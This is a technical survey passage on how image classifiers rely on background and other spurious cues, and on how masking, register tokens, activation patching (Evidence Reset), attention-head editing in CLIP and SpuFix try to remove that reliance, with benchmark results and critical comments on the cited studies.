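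We can estimate how much background remains in the bird tokens by comparing results on ordinary photographs with results on composites with swapped backgrounds, under the same mask. With late masking, the frozen patch average loses 12.5 points on the composites, and the frozen ConvNeXt loses 9.7. With early masking, both lose about 6, partly because the masks are poorer on the composites. So the bird's features contain some background in both architectures, and the transformer's aren't much worse than the ConvNeXt's.

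The ConvNeXt's head receives only the masked grid, but the transformer's head also receives the class token, which draws on the whole image and is never masked. This token is much more useful than the frozen patch average, so a head given both will rely on it heavily. That would explain why masking the patches changed nothing.

One result in the table is unexpected. A late mask on the patch tokens shouldn't affect a head that receives only the class token, yet that head's score fell from 80.35% to 75.10%. Either the masking also altered the class token or the runs differed in some other way.

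In the ConvNeXt, fine-tuning reduces late masking's advantage over no mask from 12.0 points to 2.2, while early masking keeps an advantage of 10.8. This is probably because the habitat helps predict the species in the training photographs. Even if the head receives only the features at the bird's location, training can lower the loss by encoding more information about the habitat in those features. Early masking prevents this by removing the habitat before the model processes the image.

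### Measuring what one part's features reveal about another

The same mixing happens between parts of the same object. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) divided birds and faces into parts and trained a linear classifier on the features of each part to predict attributes such as wing colour or smiling. If features are local, the wing's features should predict wing colour much better than the head's do. Their measure, part specificity, is the average precision from the correct part minus the average precision from the other parts.

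With late masking, DINOv2's part specificity was 0.032 on birds and 0.018 on faces, so the wrong part was nearly as informative as the right one. Early masking raised these scores to 0.062 and 0.265. Birds gain less because their parts really are correlated; for example, a bird's head often indicates the colour of its wings. Early masking scored higher on all seven networks where the two could be compared, including CLIP and DINOv3.

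However, the two conditions differ in token type as well as timing, and token type may explain some of the difference in results. The late features are averages of patch tokens, while the early ones are copies of the class token that can each attend to only one part.

Another test used chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the abnormalities. For RAD-DINO, a transformer pretrained on chest X-rays, the part with the strongest evidence for a finding overlapped the outline in 53% of cases with late masking and 62% with early masking. The largest change, from 40% to 90%, was for pneumothorax, or air around a collapsed lung. All the pneumothorax scores are multiples of 10%, which suggests they come from only about ten images.

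### iFAM: find the object, then classify only its patches

Early masking creates a problem because finding the object may require the context that the classifier should ignore. iFAM, a model by Aniraj and colleagues, therefore uses one transformer to find the object and a second to classify it. The first transformer takes the full image and compares each patch's features with learned prototype vectors, one for each of $K$ object parts and one for the background. Each patch gets a weight for each prototype. These weights sum to 1, and most are close to 0 or 1. The software then rounds the weights and merges the object parts into one set of patches to keep.

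The second transformer's attention mask blocks attention to and from all other patches in every block, so their content never reaches the prediction.

Rounding would normally prevent the second transformer from improving the first one's choices, because a small change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same and so gives no gradient to train on. iFAM avoids this with a straight-through estimator. It computes the prediction with the rounded mask but calculates the training updates as if the mask had not been rounded. Training can then use classification errors to correct the choice of patches.

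The second pass takes less computation than the first because it processes only the kept patches. For an object that covers 30% of the image, Aniraj and colleagues estimate that the two passes together take 22.8 billion operations, compared with 17.5 billion for a single transformer.

A second comparison of early and late masking used the true bird outlines on Waterbirds, to rule out errors in finding the object. Worst-group accuracy was 97.2% with early masking and 84.0% with late masking. iFAM reached 97.0% with masks it had learned from class labels alone. Leakage alone can't explain the 13-point difference between early and late masking, because an ordinary DINOv2 transformer, fine-tuned on full images, scored 95.8% with no mask, even though its features mix bird and background just as freely. Something else about the late-masking model, such as its pooling or training, must have lowered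 its score.

The ablations are more informative. The table gives accuracy on the 200 bird species with swapped backgrounds and worst-group accuracy on MetaShift's cats and dogs, with $K = 4$ unless noted.

| Version | Birds, swapped backgrounds | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Full iFAM | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| Soft masks instead of rounded ones | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| Second transformer frozen | 83.7% | 85.0% |
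| No classification loss in the first stage | 85.0% | 82.3% |
| One part, no assumptions about shape | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| No second transformer | 76.0% | 75.5% |

The last version masks the first transformer's features, which makes it a late-masking model. Removing the second transformer also removes the only backbone that iFAM fine-tunes in full, which could account for part of the drop. But the version with a frozen second transformer still beats the late-masking one by 7.7 points on birds and 9.5 on MetaShift, so early masking helps even without a fine-tuned backbone.

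Early masking also depends on a good choice of patches. In the fifth row, the first stage learns which patches to keep without any assumptions about the shape of parts. It can therefore keep anything that predicts the label, including a sofa under a cat. If it does, early masking leaves the sofa visible along with the cat, and the model can still use it as a shortcut.

Soft masks lowered performance by only 0.4 and 2.3 points here, probably because the weights are nearly binary before rounding. The 2026 study of object parts found a much larger effect on chest X-rays. A two-stage model's best part overlapped the radiologist's outline in 76% of cases with straight-through training and 28% with soft masks. Rounded masks without straight-through training reached only 56%, slightly below the 58% of a single-stage model. Blocking leakage wasn't enough in that case, because the model also needed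 a way to learn better masks.

On ImageNet-9, iFAM's accuracy fell by 2.4 points when backgrounds came from a random class instead of the same class, while DINOv2's fell by 6.0 points. On the original photographs, iFAM was slightly less accurate than DINOv2, at 97.5% against 98.1%.

### Removing parts and tokens at test time

iFAM assigns every patch to a part, so a user can inspect the parts and remove one from all test images without further training. The software can also choose which parts to remove by leaving out each one in turn on a validation set and discarding those whose removal consistently helps. This requires labelled images, and presumably some in which the shortcut doesn't match the label.

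A second edit removes individual tokens. For each part, the software measures how far the training tokens lie from the part's prototype and sets a threshold distance that 99% of them fall within. At test time, it treats any token beyond the threshold as background. This is meant to remove unfamiliar objects that the first transformer has wrongly labeled as part of a bird or a dog.

Aniraj and colleagues applied both edits to iFAM and to PDiscoFormer, the late-masking model that supplies iFAM's first stage. Both models use eight parts. The MetaShift scores are worst-group accuracy. The chest X-ray task is to detect pneumothorax, and the shortcut is the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. The X-ray score is the worst group's area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect ranking.

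| Edit | MetaShift, iFAM | MetaShift, late masking | X-rays, iFAM | X-rays, late masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 | 75.5 | 65.9 | 48.1 |
| Drop one part | 81.7 | 76.8 | 67.3 | 48.1 |
| Also drop unusual tokens | 83.0 | 76.8 | 69.0 | 48.2 |

The part removed from the X-rays covers the centre of the chest, where drainage tubes are common and pneumothorax is rare. After both edits, iFAM scores close to the 72.0 of a model given hand-drawn boxes. The late-masking model stays at chance, which is what we would expect if information about the tube has already spread to the features of other parts.

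These gains came with losses elsewhere. On the X-rays, the score over all images fell from 92.1 to 91.1. On MetaShift, accuracy on the worst group, dogs, rose by 4.2 points, but average accuracy rose by only 0.3. If there are equal numbers of cats and dogs, accuracy on cats must have fallen from about 90% to 87%. The test images are all indoors, and the edit removes the indoor furnishings that the model associates with cats.

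Dropping unusual tokens had smaller effects by itself. On the 200 bird species it added 0.5 to 1.1 points, and with eight parts it raised the overlap between the model's mask and the true bird from 68.6% to 72.4%. On Waterbirds, iFAM scored 97.0% without this step. A strict threshold lowered that by 0.4 points, and a looser one raised it by 0.4.

### Does training on partial images make these edits work?

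iFAM's second transformer trains on images without backgrounds, and often with parts of the object missing as well, because training randomly drops parts at a rate of 0.3. Removing the furniture at test time therefore produces an input much like those it has already processed. An ordinary classifier lacks this preparation, so iFAM's success might owe more to familiarity with partial images than to early masking.

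The late-masking model is evidence against this explanation. Its head is also trained with parts missing, at the same rate, yet removing parts hardly helps. Training with missing parts is therefore not sufficient when the mask is applied late.

It is less clear whether such training is necessary when the mask comes early, because Aniraj and colleagues report no edits on a version trained without part dropout. Other results suggest that a transformer can often manage without it. Jain and colleagues found that retraining with half the patches missing barely changed how a transformer handled dropped tokens, and Kuhn and colleagues gained 43 points on the misled group of knee X-rays by dropping tokens from a model fine-tuned on full images. But a new head added 3 to 6 points for the frozen transformers on masked bird images, so familiarity with masked images seems to help. The edits probably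 work because the mask comes early, and training on partial images makes them less harmful to accuracy.

A direct test would remove the same patches from iFAM's second transformer and from an ordinary fine-tuned one. It could also compare iFAM with and without part dropout.

### Background patches that store information about the whole image

In large transformers, some features at background locations describe the object rather than the background, which violates an assumption of late masking. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model have vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These outliers appear mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch's content is redundant because it looks like its neighbours.

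Darcet and colleagues tested what the outliers contain by training linear classifiers on a single token from each image. On CUB, a classifier given an outlier token identified the bird's species 84.9% of the time, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary patch token and 91.3% for the class token. A token's position in the image was harder to recover from outliers than from ordinary patch tokens, with 22.8% accuracy against 41.7%. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network learns to discard the content of redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

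A late mask on such a network deletes a good description of the bird along with the background. An early mask removes the same patches before the network can store anything in them, so the network has to use other tokens. Darcet and colleagues added learned tokens, called registers, as dedicated storage. Registers enter with the patches and take part in every block, and the network discards them at the end. One register removed the visible outliers, but the researchers used four in most experiments. Adding registers to DINOv2 raised its ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8%, and the share of objects that an unsupervised method located correctly in one collection rose from 35.3% to 55.4%.

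Trained registers require a new round of pretraining, but *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) adds one at test time. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, fewer than ten neurons in one layer account for most of the outliers' length. The method adds a token of zeros to the input, copies the strongest activation of each of these neurons into it, and sets the neurons to zero at every other token. This moves the outliers from the image to the new token and leaves ImageNet accuracy unchanged. Switching the neurons off everywhere reduced accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs the stored signal, but the signal doesn't have to be stored in the image tokens.

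Late masking is unsafe even with registers. Registers free background patches from storing information about the object, but a regional mask covers neither the registers nor the class token. Every bird token can attend to the registers, so background information can still reach the bird tokens through them. The late-masking version of iFAM has a backbone with registers and still scored only 76.0% on swapped backgrounds. Registers are more useful with early masking, where they provide storage when few patches remain. In iFAM's second transformer, the registers can attend only to the object.

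Outlier tokens also can't explain why late masking failed with the frozen ViT-B. In DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues found them only in the Large model and bigger ones. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the Base model has none, but found outliers in other small models, including OpenCLIP's Base model. In that model, one outlier token gave 69.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 59.2% for one ordinary token.

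Information about the object can spread into the background without producing outlier vectors. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* checks whether the patch most similar to the class token lies inside a box around the object. It did for 68.4% of images in a ResNet, 42.7% in a transformer and 41.5% in a transformer with registers. The registers removed the outliers but didn't stop the spread. Limiting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer raised the figure from 50.1% to 59.8% but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. The mixing that makes late masking fail therefore also contributes to transformers' accuracy.

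*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) traces part of the spread to the class token. The researchers followed the tokens of DINOv2's Large model through its layers. Tokens that later became outliers first attended unusually strongly to the class token, most of all in layer 15, and their vectors began to grow sharply about two layers later. When the researchers stopped all patches from attending to the class token, the outliers' average length fell by 76%, from 523 to 124, while tokens on objects shrank only from 57 to 51.

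This change needs no retraining, and it made patch features more local. On one benchmark, OpenCLIP's overlap with the true object regions rose from 33.4% to 40.5%. It might also improve late masking, though Ma and colleagues didn't test that. It would block only one of the ways background information reaches bird patches, since they could still attend to background patches directly.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about what outliers do. It found that the highest-norm patch tokens in DINOv2's Small model mostly encode texture and background structure. Disrupting the strongest features of these tokens changed the model's output by 0.3%, compared with 48% for registers. But Small is one of the sizes in which the other studies found no real outliers. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37%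 of tokens with the highest norms, whether or not they stood apart from the rest, so their result is weak evidence about larger models. It does support the importance of registers, although disrupting the registers' weakest features did almost as much damage as disrupting the strongest.

Jiang and colleagues also provide evidence that masking inside the network can work as well as masking the image if it happens early enough. In their test on about 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word written on them, CLIP labelled the object with the written word 50.5% of the time. Covering the text with its average colour reduced this to 7.6%. Moving the outliers onto the text patches, with the pixels unchanged, reduced it to 7.5%, because a token that becomes an outlier loses its local content. The edit acts on neurons in the early layers, presumably before much of the text's meaning has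 reached the other tokens.

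## At what depth does a spurious cue stop being removable?

A spurious cue usually stops being removable from its own location a little past the middle of the network. Wang and Lu measured this in a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, each trained on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars. They replaced the features at the cue's location, in one layer at a time, with those the network produces there when the cue is absent. The replacement stopped undoing the cue's effect at a median of 57% to 66% of the network's depth, depending on the dataset and architecture.

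The claim in the paper's subtitle that image classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed" applies to cues removed inside the network, after earlier layers have processed them. A cue deleted from the image before the first layer can affect the prediction only through what the deletion leaves behind, such as a fill or an outline.

### Comparing two runs of the same network

The method needs an image $x$ and a reference image $x^{\setminus q}$ without the cue $q$. For Waterbirds, the reference shows the same bird on the opposite kind of background, such as land instead of sea. For UrbanCars, Wang and Lu either swap the background in the same way or remove the object beside the car and fill in the scenery behind it. They run the trained classifier on both images and store its features at 17 points in the ResNet and 13 in the transformer.

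Let $h_l^+$ be the features at layer $l$ for the original image and $h_l^-$ those for the reference. The mask $M_l$ marks the cue's location at that layer's resolution. It includes any token or feature-map cell whose area is at least a quarter cue. The software builds a hybrid of the two runs,

$$\tilde h_l = (1 - M_l) \odot h_l^+ + M_l \odot h_l^-,$$

and passes it through the remaining layers. The transformer's class token always comes from the original run. Each layer gets its own test, starting from the two intact runs.

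Researchers call this operation activation patching. It avoids a problem with zeroing features, because the replacement values come from the same network processing a realistic image.

Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the predicted class's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) by at least 0.5. About half of the otherwise suitable pairs passed. The results therefore apply only to images in which the classifier relied on the cue.

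### Locality and withdrawability

Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect that the replacement undoes. If $z_c$ is the logit of the class predicted from the original image,

$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_c(\tilde h_l)}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})}.$$

Suppose the waterbird logit is 5 with the sea in view, 2 for the reference and 2.6 after the replacement at layer $l$. The sea adds 3 to the logit and the replacement removes 2.4 of that, so $W_l = 2.4/3 = 0.8$. A value near 0 would mean the prediction no longer depends much on the features at the sea's location.

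Locality measures how much of the difference between the two runs lies at the cue's location:

$$L_l = \frac{\sum_{u \in M_l} \lVert h_l^+(u) - h_l^-(u) \rVert_2}{\sum_{u} \lVert h_l^+(u) - h_l^-(u) \rVert_2},$$

where $u$ runs over all cells or tokens, including the class token. If the differences add up to 6 inside the mask and 4 outside it, locality is 0.6.

Locality can fall while withdrawability stays high. For example, the sea can change the bird's features in an early layer, while later layers still use evidence mostly from the sea's own location.

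Wang and Lu consider locality to have declined once it stays at or below half its initial value for two consecutive measuring points. They call the loss of withdrawability "lock-in" and date it from the first of three consecutive points at which $W_l$ is 0.2 or less.

### The influence spreads before it locks in

| | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 |
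|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that reach lock-in | 90.8% | 93.1% | 86.2% | 89.4% |
| Pairs in which locality declines first | 84.7% | 88.5% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| Median depth of lock-in | 61% | 57% | 66% | 62% |
| Range for the middle half of pairs | 54–69% | 50–65% | 57–75% | 54–71% |

The second row covers only pairs in which both changes occur. In the transformer, the median falls around the seventh of its 12 blocks. So there is a stage at which the cue has already altered features elsewhere, but replacing the features at its original location still works.

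The exact depth depends on the threshold used to define it. Averaged over the four settings, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the median depth from 62% to 69%, and raising it to 0.3 lowers the median to 56%. Enlarging the mask delays lock-in but doesn't prevent it.

Other controls suggest that the pattern is specific to the cue. Wang and Lu didn't find it when they swapped one water background for another, or when they replaced features in random regions of the same size. They also measured lock-in depth using references with an opposite background and references with a random one. Across 2,312 images, the two measurements had a rank correlation of 0.79 and typically differed by 11% of the network's depth.

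In a transformer whose head reads only the class token, replacing patch tokens after the last block can't affect the prediction, so $W_l$ must be 0 there. Some loss of withdrawability is therefore certain, and the experiment can show only how early it happens.

The ResNet result is more surprising because that network has no class token. Its head applies linear weights to the average of the final feature map, so $W_l$ at the last layer is exactly the share of the logit change that comes from cells at the cue's location. If $W_l$ is still below 0.2 at that layer, more than 80% of the background's effect comes from the few cells that are mostly bird.

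In experiments by Aniraj and colleagues, fine-tuning a ConvNeXt-B removed most of the benefit of late masking. Fine-tuning may therefore be partly responsible for strong lock-in. Wang and Lu fine-tuned all their classifiers, so it would be useful to test frozen pretrained networks.

### Evidence Reset

Wang and Lu's correction method, Evidence Reset, edits the features at the cue's location before lock-in. During training, it chooses a layer for each image by maximising

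$$\rho_l = (1 - L_l)\, W_l$$

over the layers before lock-in. Suppose three layers have locality and withdrawability of (0.9, 1.0), (0.4, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.3). Their scores are 0.10, 0.48 and 0.24, so the method picks the second.

On Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 87.6% when every image was reset at 10% of the network's depth, 90.3% at 50%, and 81.9% at 92%. Resetting very early is worse than resetting midway because the method has to reconstruct the missing features from their surroundings, and early features carry little context.

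The classifier's weights stay fixed, but two other networks need training. A small selector takes the image and the cue's mask and predicts the layer at which to reset the features, or that no reset is needed. A reset module then fills in the features at the cue's location. It is trained to match the reference run's features and prediction and to give the correct label.

At test time, Evidence Reset needs the image and a mask of the cue but no reference image. It adds 4.86 million parameters to the ResNet and 2.46 million to the transformer, and makes each prediction 7% to 8% slower. It does not require retraining the classifier, but it still needs labelled training images with masks and matching references.

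The next table averages the results over both architectures.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, cue-aligned | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, cue-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 98.1% | 47.7% | 98.3% |
| DFR | 89.8% | 97.0% | 66.2% | 96.4% |
| GroupDRO | 91.0% | 95.8% | 68.9% | 94.9% |
| Cue removed from the input | 85.7% | 93.0% | 63.8% | 90.7% |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 91.4% | 96.9% | 73.9% | 96.1% |
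| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 97.2% | 77.3% | 96.5% |
| Reset at the ideal layer | 94.8% | 97.3% | 79.1% | 96.6% |

Removing the cue from the input raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points on Waterbirds and 16 on UrbanCars, but lowered accuracy on cue-aligned images by 5 and 8 points. Evidence Reset raised worst-group accuracy more, and lowered accuracy on cue-aligned images by less than 2 points on both datasets. Most of its gain came from the trained reset module itself. Choosing the layer separately for each image added 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars compared with using one well-chosen layer for all images.

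The comparison with input removal is uneven because the reset module was trained on the benchmark, while the classifier that received the edited images wasn't retrained on them. Aniraj and colleagues found that refitting the head on masked images added 3 to 12 points. Wang and Lu report no such control, so their results don't show that removing a cue in the middle of the network works better than removing it at the input.

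They also tested whether lock-in predicts where a correction fails. They applied the trained reset module at every layer and found that the best layer came before lock-in for 83% to 91% of images. A layer chosen at random would come before lock-in roughly 60% of the time, since about that share of the network lies before it. Applying the module at the best layer before lock-in gave worst-group accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than applying it at the best layer after.

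Part of that difference may come from how the reset module is trained. For each image, it is trained only at layers before lock-in, so it gets little training at the deepest layers. This limitation doesn't affect the activation-patching results, which involve no trained module.

UrbanCars also has two spurious cues to test, the background and an object. Resetting only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 68.1%, and resetting only the object raised it to 65.8%. Resetting both at the same layer raised it to 78.3%. Allowing the object to be reset at a later layer than the background raised it to 80.1%, which suggests that the two cues are best reset at different depths.

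### Why removing the cue from the input still leaves a residual

Wang and Lu measure how completely an edit removes a cue by comparing the edited prediction $p^{\text{edit}}$ with the reference prediction $p^-$. They divide the distance between them by the distance between the original prediction $p^+$ and the reference:

$$\text{NCR} = \frac{\text{JS}(p^{\text{edit}}, p^-)}{\text{JS}(p^+, p^-)}.$$

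JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two predicted distributions are identical. The published formula has a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. This normalised cue residual is 0 if the edit reproduces the reference prediction and about 1 if it changes nothing. Removing the cue from the input left a residual of 0.36 on Waterbirds and 0.41 on UrbanCars, compared with 0.14 and 0.17 for Evidence Reset.

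The input-removal test must have used a different edit from the one that produced the reference image, because identical images would have given identical predictions and a residual of exactly 0, not 0.36. The residual therefore shouldn't be read as influence that survived the cue's removal from the image. The main text says that both edits used the same method. The appendix describes references with opposite backgrounds, random backgrounds and a flat average colour, but doesn't say which edit the input-removal test used.

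The accuracies fit random backgrounds best. If every background had changed to the opposite kind, waterbirds on land and on water would have swapped backgrounds, and worst-group accuracy would have stayed near 75.8%. With random backgrounds, about half of the waterbirds in each group would end up on water, so accuracy in both groups should be close to the average of the original two. For the network that Le and colleagues tested, that average is 84.7%, close to the 85.7% that Wang and Lu report. Random backgrounds would also explain the loss on cue-aligned images, since many of them would get a misleading background.

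If this explanation is right, the residual mostly reflects the difference between two replacement scenes. The input-removal row is then weak evidence about masking, which adds no new scenery.

Other residuals are also difficult to interpret. Waterbirds pairs a waterbird on water with a reference image of the same bird on land, which the ordinary classifier often gets wrong, so the reference isn't neutral. A reset that closely matched such references should lower cue-aligned accuracy, yet Evidence Reset kept it at 97.2%. Training on the correct labels could explain this, but leaving it out lowered cue-aligned accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. The ordinary network's residual on Waterbirds is listed as 0.89, although an unchanged prediction should score about 1. The accuracies are therefore a safer basis for comparing the methods.

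### How accurate does the mask need to be?

Wang and Lu tested Evidence Reset on Waterbirds with deliberately damaged background masks. The table shows the most severe version of each of the four kinds of damage.

| Background mask | Worst-group accuracy | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 85.4% | 0.15 |
| Enlarged by 40% | 80.9% | 0.26 |
| Shifted by 10% of the image | 78.9% | 0.32 |
| Eroded by 40% | 76.4% | 0.41 |
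| Holes covering 40% of the mask | 70.7% | 0.61 |

The undamaged mask gives 85.4% here but 93.8% in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the drops within the table are more informative than the absolute levels. Mild damage, which changed 10% of the mask's area or shifted it by 2% of the image, left worst-group accuracy between 81.4% and 84.8%.

Leaving part of the background unmasked did more harm than masking too much. Holes in the mask were worst, probably because they leave background features in many separate places. Wang and Lu therefore recommend masks that are slightly too large.

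The enlargement result needs some caution. If the background fills more than 71% of the picture, enlarging its mask by 40% covers the entire bird. Worst-group accuracy of 80.9% would then be surprisingly high, unless the birds were large or the selector often skipped the reset. Across all kinds of severe mask damage, the selector skipped the reset for 25% of images, up from 12% with undamaged masks.

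Roder and Schweighofer's background swapping has the opposite tolerance, probably because their classifier trained on many random backgrounds and could learn to ignore a leftover strip of scenery. Evidence Reset leaves the classifier's original reliance on scenery in place.

### Editing attention heads in CLIP

Lock-in rules out only corrections that change features at the cue's location. After lock-in, an edit that targets particular components of the network, wherever in the image they act, may still remove the cue.

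Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, edit individual attention heads. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so CLIP's image vector (before a final projection) is a sum of contributions:

$$E(x) = z_0 + \sum_{l,h} a_{l,h}(x) + \sum_l m_l(x),$$

where $a_{l,h}$ comes from head $h$ in layer $l$, $m_l$ comes from the feed-forward step and $z_0$ is the starting value. The similarity between $a_{l,h}$ and the text vector for "waterbird" shows how much that head directly supports the label.

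Locate-Then-Correct (LTC) uses only images whose background conflicts with the label. It compares the images CLIP misclassifies with those it classifies correctly. It treats heads that stand out in the misclassified images as spurious, and heads that stand out in the correctly classified ones as useful for recognising the class.

LTC then replaces each spurious head's contribution with its average over the dataset. For the useful heads, it strengthens the part that points along a direction $u$ separating the two classes:

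$$a \leftarrow a + u\,\frac{\langle a, u\rangle}{\langle u, u\rangle}.$$

This doubles the contribution's component along $u$. A language model describes how the classes differ, and CLIP's text encoder turns these descriptions into the directions. LTC edits the terms of the final sum, so later layers don't run again with the changed heads.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with average accuracy in brackets, for three sizes of OpenCLIP.

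| Model | Unedited | LTC | LTC with predicted groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% (72.1%) | 73.3% (74.6%) | 61.8% (72.0%) |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.5% (72.3%) | 74.6% (84.1%) | 75.5% (84.0%) |
| ViT-H/14 | 50.3% (69.5%) | 71.3% (74.9%) | 73.7% (77.4%) |

Choosing the heads requires images with group labels. CLIP can predict these labels, but using its predictions lost about half of the gain for the smallest model. The 30-point improvement for ViT-L/14 is similar to the 26 points SegDebias gained by editing the background's pixels, although the two studies used different versions of CLIP.

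In separate tests, strengthening the useful heads helped substantially more than averaging out the spurious ones. Applying both edits to random heads worked poorly, so the choice of heads matters. LTC's success is therefore only partly evidence that the shortcut sits in a few heads. It also shows that the image vector contains evidence about the bird that CLIP underweights.

LTC also improved classifiers trained on top of CLIP. It raised the worst-group accuracy of a small network trained with Just Train Twice from 72.3% to 86.4% for ViT-B/16 and from 81.6% to 89.6% for ViT-L/14. The gain for ViT-H/14 was smaller, from 85.7% to 89.1%.

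### Removing directions from the final features

Other edits target background information in the vector that enters the head. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tried this on pretrained networks with frozen weights. They scored each neuron by how much it depended on the bird's pixels compared with the background's, then fitted linear classifiers on different parts of the vector.

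| Input to the linear classifier (ResNet-50) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 neurons | 60.2% |
| The 100 neurons most focused on the bird | 67.7% |
| The label part of a learned decomposition | 78.7% |
| The 20 main components of that part | 81.7% |
| All neurons, with balanced training images | 82.9% |

Dropping background neurons helped the ResNet, so some of its neurons specialise to a degree. After a random rotation of the vector, which mixes all the neurons together, selecting neurons this way no longer helped. In DINOv2, keeping only the bird-focused neurons lowered accuracy even without a rotation, so most of its neurons probably respond to both bird and background.

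The decomposition in the third row comes from a linear autoencoder, a network trained to split a vector into parts and rebuild the original from them. One part must predict the bird, another must predict the background, and a third holds the rest. The autoencoder's training set repeats images from small groups until all groups are the same size, and an extra penalty discourages overlap between the bird and background parts.

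The last row of the table suggests a simpler explanation for these gains. A linear classifier on linearly transformed features is still a linear classifier on the original features, so the decomposition is in effect a way to find better weights. Fitting the classifier on images with balanced backgrounds worked equally well, within the margin of error, even though the feature vector still contained all the background information. (Darbinyan and colleagues used parts of the test set for this fit, to estimate the best achievable result.) For this ResNet, the problem was more how the head used the background information than that the information was present.

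Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, find directions without group labels. They break up a matrix of image vectors $A$ as

$$A \approx Z Y^\top,$$

where each column of $Y$ is a direction and each row of $Z$ says how strongly one image expresses each direction. Many choices of $Y$ fit equally well, so they rotate the directions until most images have large values on a few and values near zero on the rest. Such directions are easier to interpret from example images or captions.

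A user can then identify the directions that encode backgrounds and remove them from every image vector. This raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6% on a standard benchmark for spurious correlations. The method needs no more training, but a person or an automated procedure still has to decide which directions are spurious.

### SpuFix: correcting the score

SpuFix applies a correction even later in the network, changing only the class scores. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Spurious Features Everywhere* for ImageNet classifiers, which often label a picture of an empty bird feeder as a hummingbird.

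For each class $k$, the method multiplies the features that enter the head by that class's weights. It then applies principal component analysis to the results for the class's training images. This splits the logit into contributions from separate components:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}.$$

One component for hummingbirds responds to feeders. SpuFix removes the positive contributions of all components in the spurious set $S_k$:

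$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x), 0\}.$$

If the hummingbird logit is 9 and the feeder component contributes 4 of that, the corrected logit is 5. A real hummingbird at a feeder also loses those 4 points, but the evidence from the bird remains.

The method needs no retraining, though finding the components took some human work. One person looked at ten components for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, spending about 45 seconds per class, and a second person checked the selection. The two agreed on 322 spurious components in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues found these with a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because this training makes visualisations of its components easier to recognise. They then matched the components to similar directions in other networks.

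To test the result, they collected 75 real photographs for each of 100 spurious features, all showing the feature without the object. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), here the chance that a real image of the class gets a higher probability for that class than one of these photographs does.

| Model | AUC before | AUC after | ImageNet accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
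| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ViT-L/14 CLIP, fine-tuned | 0.912 | 0.914 | 88.2% | 88.2% |

The gain was large for the network used to find the components, but mostly small for stronger models. Those models had less room to improve, and the matched directions may capture their shortcuts less well. SpuFix barely reduces accuracy, so it is an easy addition, but much of the stronger models' reliance on spurious features remains.

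### Information a layer contains and information the prediction uses

These corrections work on information that has already spread through the network, but finding a cue in a layer doesn't show that the prediction depends on it. Researchers usually check whether a layer contains a cue by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the cue from the layer's features. To test whether the prediction uses the cue, they have to change the cue or the features and see whether the output changes.

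Wang and Lu credit this distinction partly to *Representation Is Not Reliance* (2026) by Gröbner, Arnold and Clement, which tests whether intervening on a shortcut changes the prediction. Wang and Lu also cite Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), who measured how synthetic shortcuts affect a network's features layer by layer. Locality is similar to this layer-by-layer measurement because it records changes in the features whether or not they affect the prediction. Withdrawability tests whether the network uses the shortcut, but only at one location.

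Yeo and colleagues searched CLIP for attention heads twice, once using the task of naming the bird and once using the task of naming the background. The searches found different heads. Switching off the heads from the background task sharply reduced CLIP's ability to recognise backgrounds. Switching off the spurious heads from the bird task reduced it much less, and had little effect when CLIP had to name both the bird and the background.

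Yeo and colleagues conclude that the spurious heads encode the association between background and bird, while other heads encode the background itself. If so, a correction can weaken the association while leaving the model able to recognise water. They found no such separation for gender and occupation, where the same heads encoded both.

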